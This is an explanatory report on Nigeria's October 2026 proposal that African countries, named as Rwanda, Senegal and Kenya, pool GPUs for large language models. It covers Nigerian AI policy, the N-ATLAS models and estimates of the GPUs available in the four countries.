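# Nigeria's proposal that African countries pool computing power for large-scale AI

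## What did Nigeria propose in October 2026?

In October 2026 the Nigerian government proposed that African countries pool their computing power so that researchers could take on artificial intelligence (AI) work too large for any one country. An official made the proposal in a speech at Build 2026, a two-day conference in the capital, Abuja. The official named Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya as partners and said the aim was large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

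Camara attributes the proposal to prohibitive costs and the limits of the continent's infrastructure in *Infrastructures IA : Le Nigéria propose de mutualiser la puissance de calcul*, an article on the Senegalese news site PressAfrik.

### Chips, models and GPU-hours

In AI, "compute" means the computing power used to build and run AI systems, and also the machines that supply it. Most of those machines are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed these chips to draw images for video games, which requires doing the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. AI models need the same kind of arithmetic. A typical server holds eight GPUs, and a data centre connects many servers with very fast cables.

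A large language model takes in text and predicts the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on internal numbers called parameters, usually billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers, which start out random. The computer runs a batch of text through the model, compares each prediction with the word that really came next, calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this with new batches for many thousands of rounds. When a group of GPUs trains one model, each GPU usually works through its own share of the batch, and all of them combine their results before the next round begins. That exchange is easy inside one building but harder between cities as far apart as Abuja and Nairobi.

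Fine-tuning starts with a model that somebody else has already trained. A team trains it further on a smaller set of data, such as text in Hausa or Wolof or records of conversations with farmers, until it does better at that language or task. This costs a small fraction of what it costs to train a model from scratch. Outsiders can do this because some developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and adapt.

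Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. It is far lighter work than training because the parameters no longer change. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 400 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on one server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs, which hold 640 gigabytes in total. Training the same model takes much more memory because the GPUs must also hold the pending changes and some running averages for every parameter. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 6,400 gigabytes in all, which would fill 80 such GPUs.

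Compute is usually allocated in GPU-hours, each of which is one GPU working for one hour. In February 2026, according to UNDP's *Nairobi AI Forum 2026 Drives AI Adoption and Impact* (2026), the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca and a development body, the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, announced 1.5 million GPU-hours for 130 innovators across Africa. That equals about 171 GPUs running continuously for a year. An even split would give each innovator about 11,500 GPU-hours, enough to keep one eight-GPU server busy for two months. An hour on a new chip can be worth several on an old one, so adding up GPU-hours from four countries with different machines gives only a rough total.

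### The conference

Build 2026 took place on 21 and 22 October. According to the event's website, Build Conference's *Build Africa's Shared Compute & AI Infrastructure* (2026), the Nigeria AI Collective, a network of Nigerian organisations that work on AI, hosted it "under the leadership of" the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy. Among the partners and sponsors, the site shows the logos of the ministry, of the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), whose director gave the speech, and of several foundations, including Luminate, Ford and MacArthur.

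A proposal to pool GPUs was about what one would expect from a Nigerian official at this event, since the Nigerian government led it and the organisers had put the subject in its title. Two of the programme's six tracks also covered compute. The infrastructure track focused on practical ways to expand energy supply and shared compute, and the digital sovereignty track covered regional cooperation, wider access to compute and Africa's bargaining power in the world. The other four dealt with the economy, governance and ethics, "tech justice" (fair access and local ownership), and innovation.

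The proposal did not quite match what the organisers had promised to produce, which was a roadmap for governments to give African multinationals incentives to invest in AI infrastructure. The speech was instead about machines in four countries and what their researchers could do together. The two plans could be combined if companies paid for GPUs that researchers then shared, but somebody would have to work out the terms.

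The organisers listed severe shortfalls in power, connectivity, skilled people and network bandwidth, then declared that "undoubtedly, the African compute infrastructure will be built." The shortfalls in power and bandwidth directly affect any scheme to make distant GPUs work together. Some of the funders also had doubts about who would gain from the spending. EconoTimes' *Premium Times Reports Palfrey Urged Africa to Tie AI Spending to Public Gains* (2026) summarised those doubts the day after the conference.

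### The proposal and its status

Camara gives the fullest account of the proposal, relaying reports from the Nigerian press. According to Camara, the plan is to connect Nigeria's GPUs with those of Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya. The director of NCAIR, standing in for the communications minister, told the conference that combining the GPUs would let the countries develop together large language models that none of them could run alone.

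A shorter version appeared in English on 23 October, in Whitehead's (2026) *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa's Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*, on the news site iAfrica. Whitehead summarised the idea as African countries pooling their computing resources so that researchers across the continent could run large-scale work that none could manage alone. Camara describes a plan for four countries to work on language models, whereas Whitehead describes one for the whole continent that covers large-scale AI work in general. Perhaps the director gave the broad idea first and the four countries as a starting point. A scheme for four governments would need very different rules from one for more than fifty.

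Camara's account uses the French verb *exécuter* (to run or execute), which makes much more sense here if it covers training. The reference to developing models together supports that reading. If the verb meant inference, the claim would be hard to defend, since a country with one good server can run a very large model. Serving millions of people takes many servers, but each can answer its own share of the requests, so they don't need to be linked across borders. The choice of verb is weak evidence, though, because the director presumably spoke in English, Nigerian reporters chose what to print, and Camara put it into French.

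Camara reports that the NCAIR director represented the minister, while Tokede (2026), in *Nigeria*, a report for the Lagos newspaper This Day, places the minister in the audience for the keynote address by Luminate's chief executive. Both may be right, since the conference lasted two days. But Tokede's report is dated 2 November and places the keynote "yesterday", more than a week after the conference closed, so its details are not entirely reliable. The discrepancy matters little, because an official who speaks for a minister states the ministry's position whether or not the minister is present.

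"Proposes", the verb in the headline, is a safer description of what the director did than Camara's word "strategy", which suggests a document with a plan in it. The reported remarks don't announce a policy or report an agreement. They include a purpose, a type of machine and a list of partners, but no sum of money, starting date, number of GPUs, technical design or mention of a signature. They also leave open who would own the resulting models and who would decide which researchers went first.

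In July 2026, three months before the speech, African ministers and heads of delegation met in the same city, Abuja, under the African Telecommunications Union and made a firmer commitment, a declaration on internet access. GSMA (2026), the trade body for mobile operators, welcomed the declaration as committing governments to particular policies. Declarations of this kind often achieve little, but they have a text and known parties, so a journalist can check on them a year later. GSMA also joined partners in launching an African AI project, ATLAS Umoja, backed by the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo. At another session of the union that month, a director read out a call from the permanent secretary of Nigeria's communications ministry for regional cooperation on connectivity, skills and data protection (allAfrica, 2026). The October speech is more specific than that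 call because it has named partners and a product, but it has none of the declaration's standing.

Kenya is the only one of the three proposed partners that also backed ATLAS Umoja, which shows some willingness to work with Nigeria on AI but is not evidence that it agreed to link GPUs. The reported wording of the October proposal does not mention any agreement from Rwanda, Senegal or Kenya, or any prior consultation with them, so for now it seems that Nigeria named the partners it wanted. It is unclear whether any of the three has replied since, or whether Nigeria has taken a further step. The Build Conference programme included closed-door roundtables for governments and investors, so officials could have discussed the idea there without the press reporting it. Tokede's November report covered the Luminate keynote and did not mention pooling.

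*MacArthur President urges Africa to move from AI talk to action* (Hashim, 2026) covers another session of the same conference, but its call to move from talk to action would apply to the proposal too.

### What "pooling" could mean

"Pooling compute" can describe at least three arrangements, which differ in cost, difficulty and what a researcher gets out of them. To compare them using invented numbers, suppose that four countries have one site each, with 100, 50, 30 and 20 GPUs of the same type, and that a team wants to train a model that needs 120,000 GPU-hours. Training would take 50 days at the largest site alone and 250 days at the smallest.

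In joint training, GPUs at several sites work on one model at the same time. All 200 GPUs would finish the run in 25 days if no site had to wait for another. The run would take longer in practice, because the results of each round have to travel over long-distance links and a fault at one site can delay the rest. One way to reduce the delay is low-communication training, in which each site works alone for many steps between exchanges of updates.

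Job sharing puts much less load on the network. Each job runs at a single site, which a common booking system picks from all those in the pool. The data and the finished model cross a border, but the constant exchange between GPUs stays inside one building. No job can be bigger than the biggest site allows, so the run in the example still takes 50 days. For a researcher in the country with 20 GPUs, though, the same run would take 250 days at home, so job sharing brings a larger gain there than joint training brings to the country with 100 GPUs. Job sharing also gets more work out of the same chips, because jobs queued at one site can run on idle machines at another.

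The third arrangement is a shared centre, where several countries pay for one large machine and divide up the time on it. A centre with 200 GPUs would do the run in 25 days with no long-distance exchange. This is the simplest of the three arrangements to engineer, but probably the hardest for a finance minister to accept, because it means sending money abroad for a building that another country will host. The centre also wouldn't use the GPUs that the four countries already own unless they shipped them to the new site.

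Camara's wording fits joint training best. The plan, as reported, is to connect the countries' GPUs to produce models that no single country could run, and joint training would do both. A shared centre would not require connecting those GPUs. Job sharing could not produce such models, because each job has to fit on one site, and that site's owner could have run it alone. Even for joint training, "could not run alone" has to be read loosely, because a small site with enough memory can often finish a big job given enough time. The phrase has to mean that no country could do the job in a tolerable time, or that the model would not fit on its machines.

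Whitehead's wording is looser and could equally describe a shared centre. It might even describe job sharing, if "none could manage" refers to all the work that researchers across Africa want to do rather than to any single job. "Interconnect" is also imprecise. An official could use it to mean a common login and a shared queue, while an engineer might think of fibre-optic cable and synchronised training. The scheme's cost and feasibility depend on which meaning was intended, which the reported speech does not make clear.

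## Why did the proposal come from Nigeria?

The Nigerian government had treated its shortage of compute as a national problem for at least two years before the Abuja speech. It had also released a language model, N-ATLAS, and joined four other African governments in a project to extend that work. Sharing GPUs was a fairly natural next step, although Nigerian policy until then had mostly aimed to build machines in Nigeria or attract companies that would.

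### Compute in the national strategy

NCAIR is older than the strategy. It grew out of a plan by Nigeria's National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) and has its offices and a fabrication workshop in the Wuye district of Abuja. According to *National Centre for AI and Robotics*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, the centre also works on robotics, drones and connected devices, and its remit includes new businesses and jobs, so it is not primarily a computing centre.

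In April 2024 the communications ministry (FMCIDE) brought about 120 Nigerian experts together for four days to begin a national AI strategy. Its draft, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024), followed in August. Infrastructure was the first of the draft's five "pillars". The ministry wanted national high-performance computing centres that researchers, start-ups and businesses could use, and support for AI chips and software, preferably Nigerian. It also wanted AI clusters that drew less than half their power from the national grid, to protect the supply to households, and tax breaks for companies that invested in data centres.

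In the draft, the ministry cited a ranking that put Nigeria 61st out of 62 countries for AI investment, innovation and implementation, and counted only six data centres, run by five operators. It also wrote of a "massive opportunity" for Nigeria to lead Africa in AI. But all four infrastructure measures were national. For international collaboration, the ministry called for an alliance with leading research institutions and companies around the world, not for sharing computing power with other African countries.

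The government launched the strategy in Lagos in April 2025 (Ozibo, 2025, *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*). It published the final text that September and kept the five pillars. The strategy covers 2025 to 2029, according to Buza and Taha's (2026) overview of Nigerian AI policy. The contributors listed in NCAIR's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) include one person from a Rwandan technology policy centre and one from Qhala, a Kenyan technology company. So the ministry had contacts in two of the three countries it later named, though neither contributor could commit a government to anything.

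The closest forerunner of the October proposal came from NITDA a year earlier. It made most of the case for a pool but did not propose one. In October 2025 NITDA's director-general, Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, told a data centre conference in Lagos that African countries needed their own data and the computing power to use it. According to THISDAY's *Africa Must Harness Data, Computing Power to Develop AI, Says NITDA DG* (2025), Abdullahi blamed fragmented and uncertain policy for keeping large technology companies away, and asked whether Africans could not build the systems themselves.

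### N-ATLAS

By then Nigeria could cite its own AI models, released as N-ATLAS. The communications minister, Bosun Tijani, had announced them in New York in September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, and called N-ATLAS "the first step in a broader journey" towards African leadership in AI (TechAfrica News, 2025). The release consists of one text model and four speech recognition models tuned to Nigerian accents, and it covers Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and English.

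Awarri Technologies, a Nigerian company, developed N-ATLAS with the ministry. According to Awarri's technical description, *N-ATLaS-LLM*, the text model is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3 8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters from the American company Meta. Meta had already done most of the expensive work by training Llama-3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Awarri added about 392 million, roughly one for every 38,000 of Meta's.

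The added text consisted of instructions paired with good answers, about 318,000 of them in English and 200,000 in each of the other three languages. Some came from public datasets. Awarri translated others with Google Translate and OpenAI's models, and generated more from Nigerian web pages, including the news sites BBC Pidgin and Punch. People then checked and corrected samples. Translation can quickly produce 200,000 examples in Igbo, but it can pass on the translation system's mistakes, and some of the translated questions may still be about American life.

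Engineers call training on such pairs supervised fine-tuning. Awarri used an "8-bit" version of the standard training algorithm, which stores each of a parameter's running averages in one byte instead of four. This cuts the memory needed from about 16 bytes per parameter to 10, or from about 128 gigabytes to 80 for this model.

Awarri does not give the number of GPU-hours, but a rough estimate is possible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations on decimal numbers (FLOP) per parameter per token. With eight billion parameters and 392 million tokens, one pass through the data takes about 1.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. An Nvidia A100, a GPU that came out in 2020, performs perhaps 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second in practice, so one pass would take around 35 GPU-hours. A single eight-GPU server would finish one pass in under five hours and ten passes in less than two days.

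Awarri published ratings by human judges, on a scale of one to five. An outside team's paper, *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025), then used standard tests to compare N-ATLAS with Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama-3 8B on seven kinds of task, including translation, mathematics and reading comprehension. The test scores below are averages over all seven, out of 100. "With examples" means the prompt included five or more solved examples.

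| Language | Human rating of N-ATLAS | Llama-3, no examples | N-ATLAS, no examples | N-ATLAS, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.21 | 54.8 | 62.8 | 72.1 |
| Hausa | 3.98 | 28.9 | 44.1 | 54.6 |
| Igbo | 3.87 | 27.7 | 38.7 | 49.3 |
| Yoruba | 2.69 | 24.4 | 38.4 | 47.9 |

The human ratings are hard to use. Awarri gives none for Llama-3, so the ratings can't show what the fine-tuning added. Some also look odd. The Hausa answers got a perfect 5.00 for usefulness and 1.11 for bias and fairness, from only 140 evaluations.

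The tests are better evidence, but they probably overstate the gain. Llama-3 scored 30.8 on reading comprehension in English, where guessing among four answers would give 25. It reads English much better than that, so something in the test format must have lowered its score. Sorting news by topic is a fairer comparison because Llama-3 could handle the format, scoring 74.1 in English. On the same task in Yoruba, Llama-3 scored 23.7 and N-ATLAS scored 64.9. That is a large improvement for so little compute, though N-ATLAS still does much better in English than in any of the other three languages.

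Anyone who accepts the terms can download N-ATLAS, but the licence limits each project to 1,000 active users a month. Larger projects have to buy a commercial licence from Awarri. A university can use N-ATLAS freely for research, but a state government that wanted to run a public chatbot would soon reach the limit.

N-ATLAS is a weak argument for pooling GPUs across borders, since one server was enough to make it. The case for pooling would have to rest on future models. Nigeria will need vastly more compute if it wants a model that Africans have trained from scratch, rather than an American one with Nigerian languages added. The October proposal makes most sense as an attempt to train a model from scratch, although the director of NCAIR did not draw this distinction in the remarks the press reported.

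### ATLAS Umoja AI

Other organisations were already working on African language models at a larger scale. In October 2025 GSMA (2025) announced a joint project in Kigali, Rwanda, with mobile operators such as MTN, Airtel and Orange, and with African AI companies and research groups, including Awarri. The partners wanted to close gaps in data, compute, talent and policy. GSMA has since moved the work to ATLAS Umoja AI, according to GSMA's *The African AI Languages Model Project*.

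ATLAS Umoja AI ("umoja" is Swahili for unity) was launched on 24 July 2026 by GSMA, the five governments and the companies Awarri, Zindi, Pawa AI and Mozisha. Tijani presented it as the continental successor to N-ATLAS, and Awarri's chief executive promised to contribute lessons from that model. GSMA said in the launch announcement that members would share expertise, datasets and best practice, but the announcement contains no pledge of GPUs or of money to rent them. Compute had been one of the four gaps in 2025, and nine months later the partners apparently still had no plan to provide it, a gap the October proposal would fill.

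ATLAS Umoja AI and the proposed pool have mostly different members, however. Besides Nigeria, ATLAS Umoja includes Benin, Kenya, Namibia and Togo, and only Kenya is also an October partner. Perhaps Nigeria chose the October partners for their machines and the July partners for their interest in language data. A team that wanted to train a model on ATLAS Umoja's datasets with the pool's GPUs would have to deal with both groups of governments.

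### Other governments and other plans in 2026

Other African governments were also discussing compute before Nigeria made its proposal. *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure* (Ndege, 2026) reports that AI "took centre stage" when African leaders met in Nairobi on 12 May 2026 for the Africa Forward Summit. A few years earlier, Ndege writes, AI policy on the continent had been about ethics, digital literacy and help for start-ups. Now governments were discussing cloud infrastructure, control over their own data, local language models and regional computing capacity. The last two together come close to what Nigeria proposed five months later. Nigeria's contribution was to name partners for an idea that was already being discussed. Kenya may have been one of them partly because it hosted the summit.

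At home, the ministry was still designing the National AI Trust, a body to steer its AI investments. Blueprint's *FG appoints Aigboje Aig-Imoukhuede into National AI Trust*, an article on the appointment of the chairman of the banking group Access Holdings, reports that the federal cabinet approved the trust in February 2025. *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* (2025), another entry in the OECD database, describes a planned body of ten experts and two ministers who would raise resources, oversee AI development and direct investment.

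Tijani presented the "vision" for the Trust in London on 12 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *National Artificial Intelligence Trust*), 16 months after the cabinet's approval. The host, Warwick Business School, announced that participants would discuss how to structure, fund and govern the Trust, questions that would normally be settled before appointing members. Further meetings followed in Lagos and Abuja, with the Nigerian innovation centre CcHUB leading the research and design (CcHUB, *Shaping the Nigeria AI Trust*). The Trust would be an obvious channel for Nigeria's share of the cost of a pool, but it would first need a budget.

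On 31 July Tijani welcomed an International Monetary Fund (IMF) report that had named Nigeria as a leading African AI economy, and pointed to a build-out of six initiatives (Whitehead, 2026, *Tijani Welcomes IMF's Naming of Nigeria as a Leading African AI Economy*). *Nigeria's AI Moment* (Esene, 2026), a favourable article from the same day, describes the ministry's work as policy reform, digital infrastructure, talent development, innovation and access to investment. It also cites the IMF's estimate that widespread use of AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4 per cent over a decade. Countries could get much of that benefit by using models trained elsewhere.

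The ministry's largest infrastructure plan is for fibre, not GPUs. Tijani was trying to raise $2 billion for Project BRIDGE, which would lay 90,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable across Nigeria, according to FMCIDE's *Dr. ‘Bosun Tijani Unveils Nigeria’s AI Trust Vision at Warwick Business School*. The cable would help connect Nigerian universities to a shared machine, wherever it was, but a domestic network would not by itself link Nigeria to other countries such as Kenya.

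The government looks mainly to private money for data centres. In August 2026 NITDA published its *National Cloud Investment Strategy* (2026), which aims to make Nigeria the "preferred destination" for cloud infrastructure, very large data centres and "sovereign compute". This aim is in tension with the October proposal, because Kenya, Rwanda and Senegal could reasonably want the same investors, and a country that attracts them has less need of a pool. Tijani still called private investment essential after the conference, at an event that *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive* (Jeremiah, 2026) reported on 3 November. Later that month NITDA called for "deliberate investment" and technology made in Nigeria, according to *NITDA calls for local technology development to strengthen AI trust* (Alimi, 2026).

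### What Nigeria has built

The government's account of its progress mixes finished work with promises. NCAIR's April 2026 review, *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation*, lists $1.85 billion as "Total AI Investment" among its headline figures, but the preface describes the same sum as commitments. More than $1.6 billion of it is for data centres, and the projects listed are mostly private. Tijani warned in the foreword that not everything in the review was due to the strategy, which is fair, since a mobile operator such as MTN has its own reasons to build a data centre.

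The review also lists as "launched" a $7.5 million fund, backed by the Gates Foundation, for expanding promising AI projects. Two months later, the government inaugurated the accompanying hub and unveiled the fund, according to *Nigeria inaugurates AI scaling hub, unveils $7.5m fund for public sector innovation* (Oluokun, 2026). Anyone adding up Nigerian announcements could easily count that money twice. The GPUs at Kasi, a large data centre in Lagos, need the same caution because NSIA, Nigeria's sovereign wealth fund, writes that the site "will house" them.

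N-ATLAS is available to download, and outsiders have tested it. Nigerian groups have also made five other language and speech models and recorded thousands of hours of speech, and a government scheme has given grants to 45 researchers and start-ups. These are mostly products of people and data, and none is a public computing centre of the kind the ministry put first in its 2024 draft.

NCAIR has very little computing power of its own. Its website lists 100 virtual processors, 100 gigabytes of memory and 100 terabytes of storage, all supplied by Galaxy Backbone, a state-owned network company. It lists no GPUs. The page is undated and may be out of date, and NCAIR may have access to GPUs elsewhere. But if the figures still hold, one pass through the N-ATLAS training data would take about three months on these processors, compared with a few hours on one GPU server. NCAIR would then be asking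 other countries to connect their GPUs when it had none of its own to contribute, and Nigeria's share would have to come from a university, a company or a new purchase.

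## How many AI chips do the four countries have?

There seems to be no full count of the GPUs in Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal and Kenya. Senegal's Taouey supercomputer, which has 48, is the only sizeable state-owned machine in the four countries with a published GPU count. Companies are bringing in many more GPUs, mainly to Nigeria, but they rarely give numbers, and a government would have to pay to use them.

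### The Africa Compute Tracker

The nearest thing to a count is the Africa Compute Tracker, an online map that accompanies *Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI in sub-Saharan Africa. They built the map from manufacturers' reports, academic publications, government records and company partnerships, and anyone can report a missing machine through a public form. It focuses on systems faster than 0.2 petaFLOPS (one petaFLOPS is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second). It covers only Nvidia chips, as of September 2025, and leaves out machines that were still planned or under construction.

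Manouan and colleagues list five African supercomputing systems, in Tunisia, Morocco, South Africa, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire. Together they have about 148 GPUs, including 32 that Morocco added after its machine opened. Senegal's Taouey has almost a third of the GPUs. The list includes no systems in Nigeria, Kenya or Rwanda.

The lack of records is only weak evidence that there are no chips. Manouan and colleagues acknowledge that many machines installed by African governments and local firms are poorly documented or impossible to verify, so a university in Nairobi or Ibadan could easily own a GPU server or two that nobody has reported. The evidence is stronger for Rwanda, because two of the paper's four authors work at Carnegie Mellon University's campus in Kigali and would probably have heard of a large public machine there.

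The speeds in the list are also not directly comparable. Manouan and colleagues put Taouey at 0.54 petaFLOPS, about a tenth of the figure for Tunisia's single server of eight A100s. That is only 11 trillion FLOP a second for each of Taouey's Nvidia V100 GPUs. Nvidia rates the V100 at up to 125 trillion in the less precise arithmetic that AI uses, which is the kind the Tunisian figure is based on. At that rate, Taouey would reach about 6 petaFLOPS, roughly level with the Tunisian server.

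Even so, Taouey is small by current standards. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs nearly 1,000 trillion FLOP a second in the same arithmetic, so Senegal's 48 GPUs together match about six H100s, fewer than one standard server holds. The V100 dates from 2017 and cannot run some of the software that speeds up training on later chips, so six is a slight overestimate.

### Senegal and Rwanda

Taouey is a national machine, so the Senegalese government could presumably commit it to a pool. That would take computing time from existing users, who have reportedly used it for climate models, agricultural research and tools for Senegalese languages. Senegal also opened a national data centre at Diamniadio, near Dakar, in 2021. The World Economic Forum (2025) cites it as a sign of growing investment in advanced compute, but gives no number of GPUs. A national data centre does not need GPUs for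 its main job of storing government records and running public websites.

Rwanda has three data centres, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026), but no publicly documented GPU cluster. Some Rwandan organisations can use GPUs through an agreement between the Rockefeller Foundation and Cassava Technologies, a pan-African data centre and network company. Under the agreement, Cassava is giving the foundation's grantees in eight countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, access to its compute. Cassava has not named Rwanda as a site for its GPUs, so the agreement gives Rwandans access to machines abroad but no computing power that Rwanda could contribute to a pool. On present evidence, Rwanda would join mainly as a user.

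### Nigeria's public machines

Nigeria probably has more computing power to offer than the 100 virtual processors listed on the NCAIR website. When Tijani relaunched the centre in April 2024, the figure was over 2,500, with a petabyte of storage at Galaxy Backbone, according to Nairametrics' *Former minister Isa Pantami slams Bosun Tijani for relaunching NCAIR* (2024). The larger number would cut one pass through the N-ATLAS training data from about three months to four days. These are still shares of ordinary processors, and the minister's list of new equipment did not include GPUs.

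If the director of NCAIR had particular Nigerian GPUs in mind, they were probably those in the shared AI compute that the federal government launched in June 2026, together with the AI scaling hub and its $7.5 million fund. Galaxy Backbone hosts the machines and the Gates Foundation supports them. Onyemachi (2026) reports in *NAISH*, written for the news site Techeconomy, that researchers, start-ups and public institutions can all use them. The shared compute opened four months before the speech in Abuja and is the first thing Nigeria has launched that resembles the public computing centre in its 2024 draft strategy.

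Onyemachi reports neither the number nor the type of chips, but the size of the fund gives a very rough upper limit. Manouan and colleagues put the price of a server with eight H100s at $300,000 to $500,000, so the whole $7.5 million would buy 15 to 25 servers, or 120 to 200 GPUs. The true number is probably lower, since the fund is not meant for hardware, but it could be higher if the Gates Foundation paid for the machines separately.

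### Nigeria's commercial sites

Companies own most of the GPUs that have reached Nigeria or soon will. Three large sites are mentioned most often, and their opening dates have changed.

Kasi Cloud has a campus in the Lekki area of Lagos. Techpoint Africa gave April 2026 as the opening date for the 5.5-megawatt first phase, and Kasi Cloud launched the site in May (Adeleke, 2026, *AI-ready Hyperscale Data Centre Launched In Lagos*). The campus is designed to grow to about 100 megawatts. Nigeria's sovereign wealth fund is a partner, which may give the government some influence, but the fund's stake doesn't entitle researchers to free use of the machines.

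Airtel's data centre company, Nxtra, is building a 38-megawatt site at Eko Atlantic, on the Lagos coast. TechCabal's *Airtel bets on AI with $120 million data centre* gives 2026 as the opening date and reports that a first batch of GPUs had already arrived. Techpoint Africa later gave 2028 as the target, which is the safer date to plan around. GPUs lose value quickly as new models come out. Unless Airtel is using the first batch elsewhere, those chips could be several years old before the site opens.

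MTN opened the first phase of a data centre in Ikeja, also in Lagos, in July 2025. Techpoint Africa reports that a second phase with GPUs was due by late 2026. It is now late 2026, and it is unclear whether the GPUs have arrived.

Smaller providers may matter more for now because at least one has GPUs that outsiders are using. Udu Technologies rents out GPUs in Nigeria through its AGH Cloud service. AfricaNewsAnalysis' *How a former Nvidia employee is ensuring Africa has access to AI* (2026) describes one customer, a project to reduce gender bias in African-language data, which had faced queues of several weeks at foreign cloud companies. The project trained its model on AGH Cloud in 18 hours of GPU time, compared with 30 days before, and paid about 30 per cent less than the alternatives it had considered. The article doesn't describe the hardware behind the 30-day figure, so the speed-up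 is hard to interpret, but the job shows that GPUs in Nigeria are running and available to rent. Techsoma Africa reports that Itana, which is developing a business district near Lagos, has also invested in a GPU cluster.

None of these companies appears to have published how many GPUs it has in Nigeria. The companies and the journalists who cover them usually give a data centre's size in megawatts, which is a poor guide to the number of chips. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so Kasi's 5.5 megawatts could power about 4,300 H100s if the site held nothing else. The site could also have no GPUs and use its power for other servers, such as those that store a bank's payment records.

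Even the power capacity of Nigeria's data centres is uncertain. Techpoint Africa reports about 86 megawatts of operating capacity, and elsewhere in the same article more than 30 megawatts of "IT load", the power that goes to the computers. Whitehead (2026), in *Nigeria Targets 200MW of Data Centre Capacity*, puts the IT load at about 50 megawatts in October 2026. Nanyang Technological University's *Nvidia and Zimbabwean billionaire to boost African AI capacity* (2025) gives a much higher figure of 140 megawatts. Some of the difference is presumably because some figures include power for the whole building and others only for the computers in it.

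### Kenya and the Olkaria project

Kenya has 19 operating data centres, more than any other country in East Africa, but its public GPUs are as hard to find as Rwanda's. Nanyang Technological University puts Kenya's data centre capacity at 79 megawatts, while allAfrica, citing a 2025 industry report, puts the live load for all of East Africa at 30 megawatts. If both figures are right, much of Kenya's capacity is unused and could hold new machines.

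The largest plan for Kenya fell through. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, with an investment of at least $1 billion. Techpoint Africa and Manouan and colleagues still list the project among Africa's upcoming facilities, but allAfrica reported in June 2026 that it "did not proceed."

allAfrica's account comes mainly from Sandy Okoth, an official at Kenya's investment agency. The partners wanted to start with 100 megawatts and later expand to one gigawatt, in a country that produces about 3,000 megawatts and uses about 2,400 at its peak. Okoth said the project would have taken more than half of Kenya's power. On Okoth's own figures it would have taken a third of production, which is still a huge share for one customer, while the first phase would have needed only about 3 per cent.

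According to Okoth, the bigger obstacle was that G42 reportedly wanted the Kenyan state to guarantee the full expansion, which would have left taxpayers liable if the private investment failed. The government instead offered policy changes, such as cheaper off-peak electricity and letting companies buy power directly from private producers over the state's lines. A research pool could benefit from both, since training runs can often wait until night.

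Cassava's plans are now the main prospect for a large number of GPUs in Kenya. These plans are also commercial, so Kenya's government is in much the same position as Nigeria's, except that it has not announced a public machine like the one at Galaxy Backbone.

### Larger clusters elsewhere in Africa

According to Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US$700m AI data centre rollout across Africa*, Cassava's project began with 3,000 Nvidia GPUs for a site in South Africa, and a further 12,000 would follow in Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Morocco over three to four years. That makes 15,000 in total, whereas Manouan and colleagues give up to 12,000 for all five countries. Neither source breaks its total down by country. In November 2025 Cassava launched a service renting out GPUs, and TechAfrica News' *Cassava Technologies Launches Africa's First GPU-as-a-Service, Strengthening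 AI Sovereignty* (2025) named the same five countries without giving chip numbers.

In August 2026 four companies announced that they had begun installing more than 400 of Nvidia's newer B300 GPUs at another South African data centre. According to tech.africa's *400 NVIDIA GPUs to power a South African AI cloud* (2026), they gave a speed of 7.2 exaFLOPS (7,200 petaFLOPS) for the 50 servers but did not state the precision of the arithmetic or when service would start. That is 144 petaFLOPS per server, the top of the range that Manouan and colleagues give for a B300 server. Nvidia reaches that number with very low-precision arithmetic, which suits inference better than training. For ordinary training the cluster would equal roughly 900 H100s, or about 150 times the computing power of Taouey. The University of Cape Town is also setting up a cluster for AI research.

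The four countries' stocks of AI chips are large only by African standards. Guy Zibi of the research firm Xalam Analytics estimates that Africa has about 0.2 per cent of the world's AI compute and less than 1 per cent of its total computing capacity, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap*. Rich countries had 97 per cent of the combined capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2025, according to the World Bank's *Compute*.

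*Africa Is Not Ready for the AI Era*, an opinion piece by the South African investor Meka, describes speakers at an event celebrating Africa's rise from 80 GPUs to 2,000. Meka contrasts that with 38,000 in India's national AI programme and about 350,000 H100s that Meta alone deployed in 2024. The 2,000 is hard to reconcile with the 3,000 that Cassava reportedly received at one site. The speakers may have left out some commercial GPUs, since Meka calls the 2,000 "sovereign", or Cassava may not yet have switched on all of its own.

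### Power, cooling and idle machines

The number of installed GPUs overstates what researchers can use. *Mapping Scientific Computing to Power Research, Big Data, and AI in Africa* (Korir, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of African research institutions that ran in March and April 2026 and yielded 67 usable responses. Each institution's computing was scored from 0 to 3. The average was 1.20, and GPUs were among the weakest areas. The average may not hold for African universities in general, because the institutions described their own computing and the organisers recruited them mainly through the organisers' own mailing lists and professional networks.

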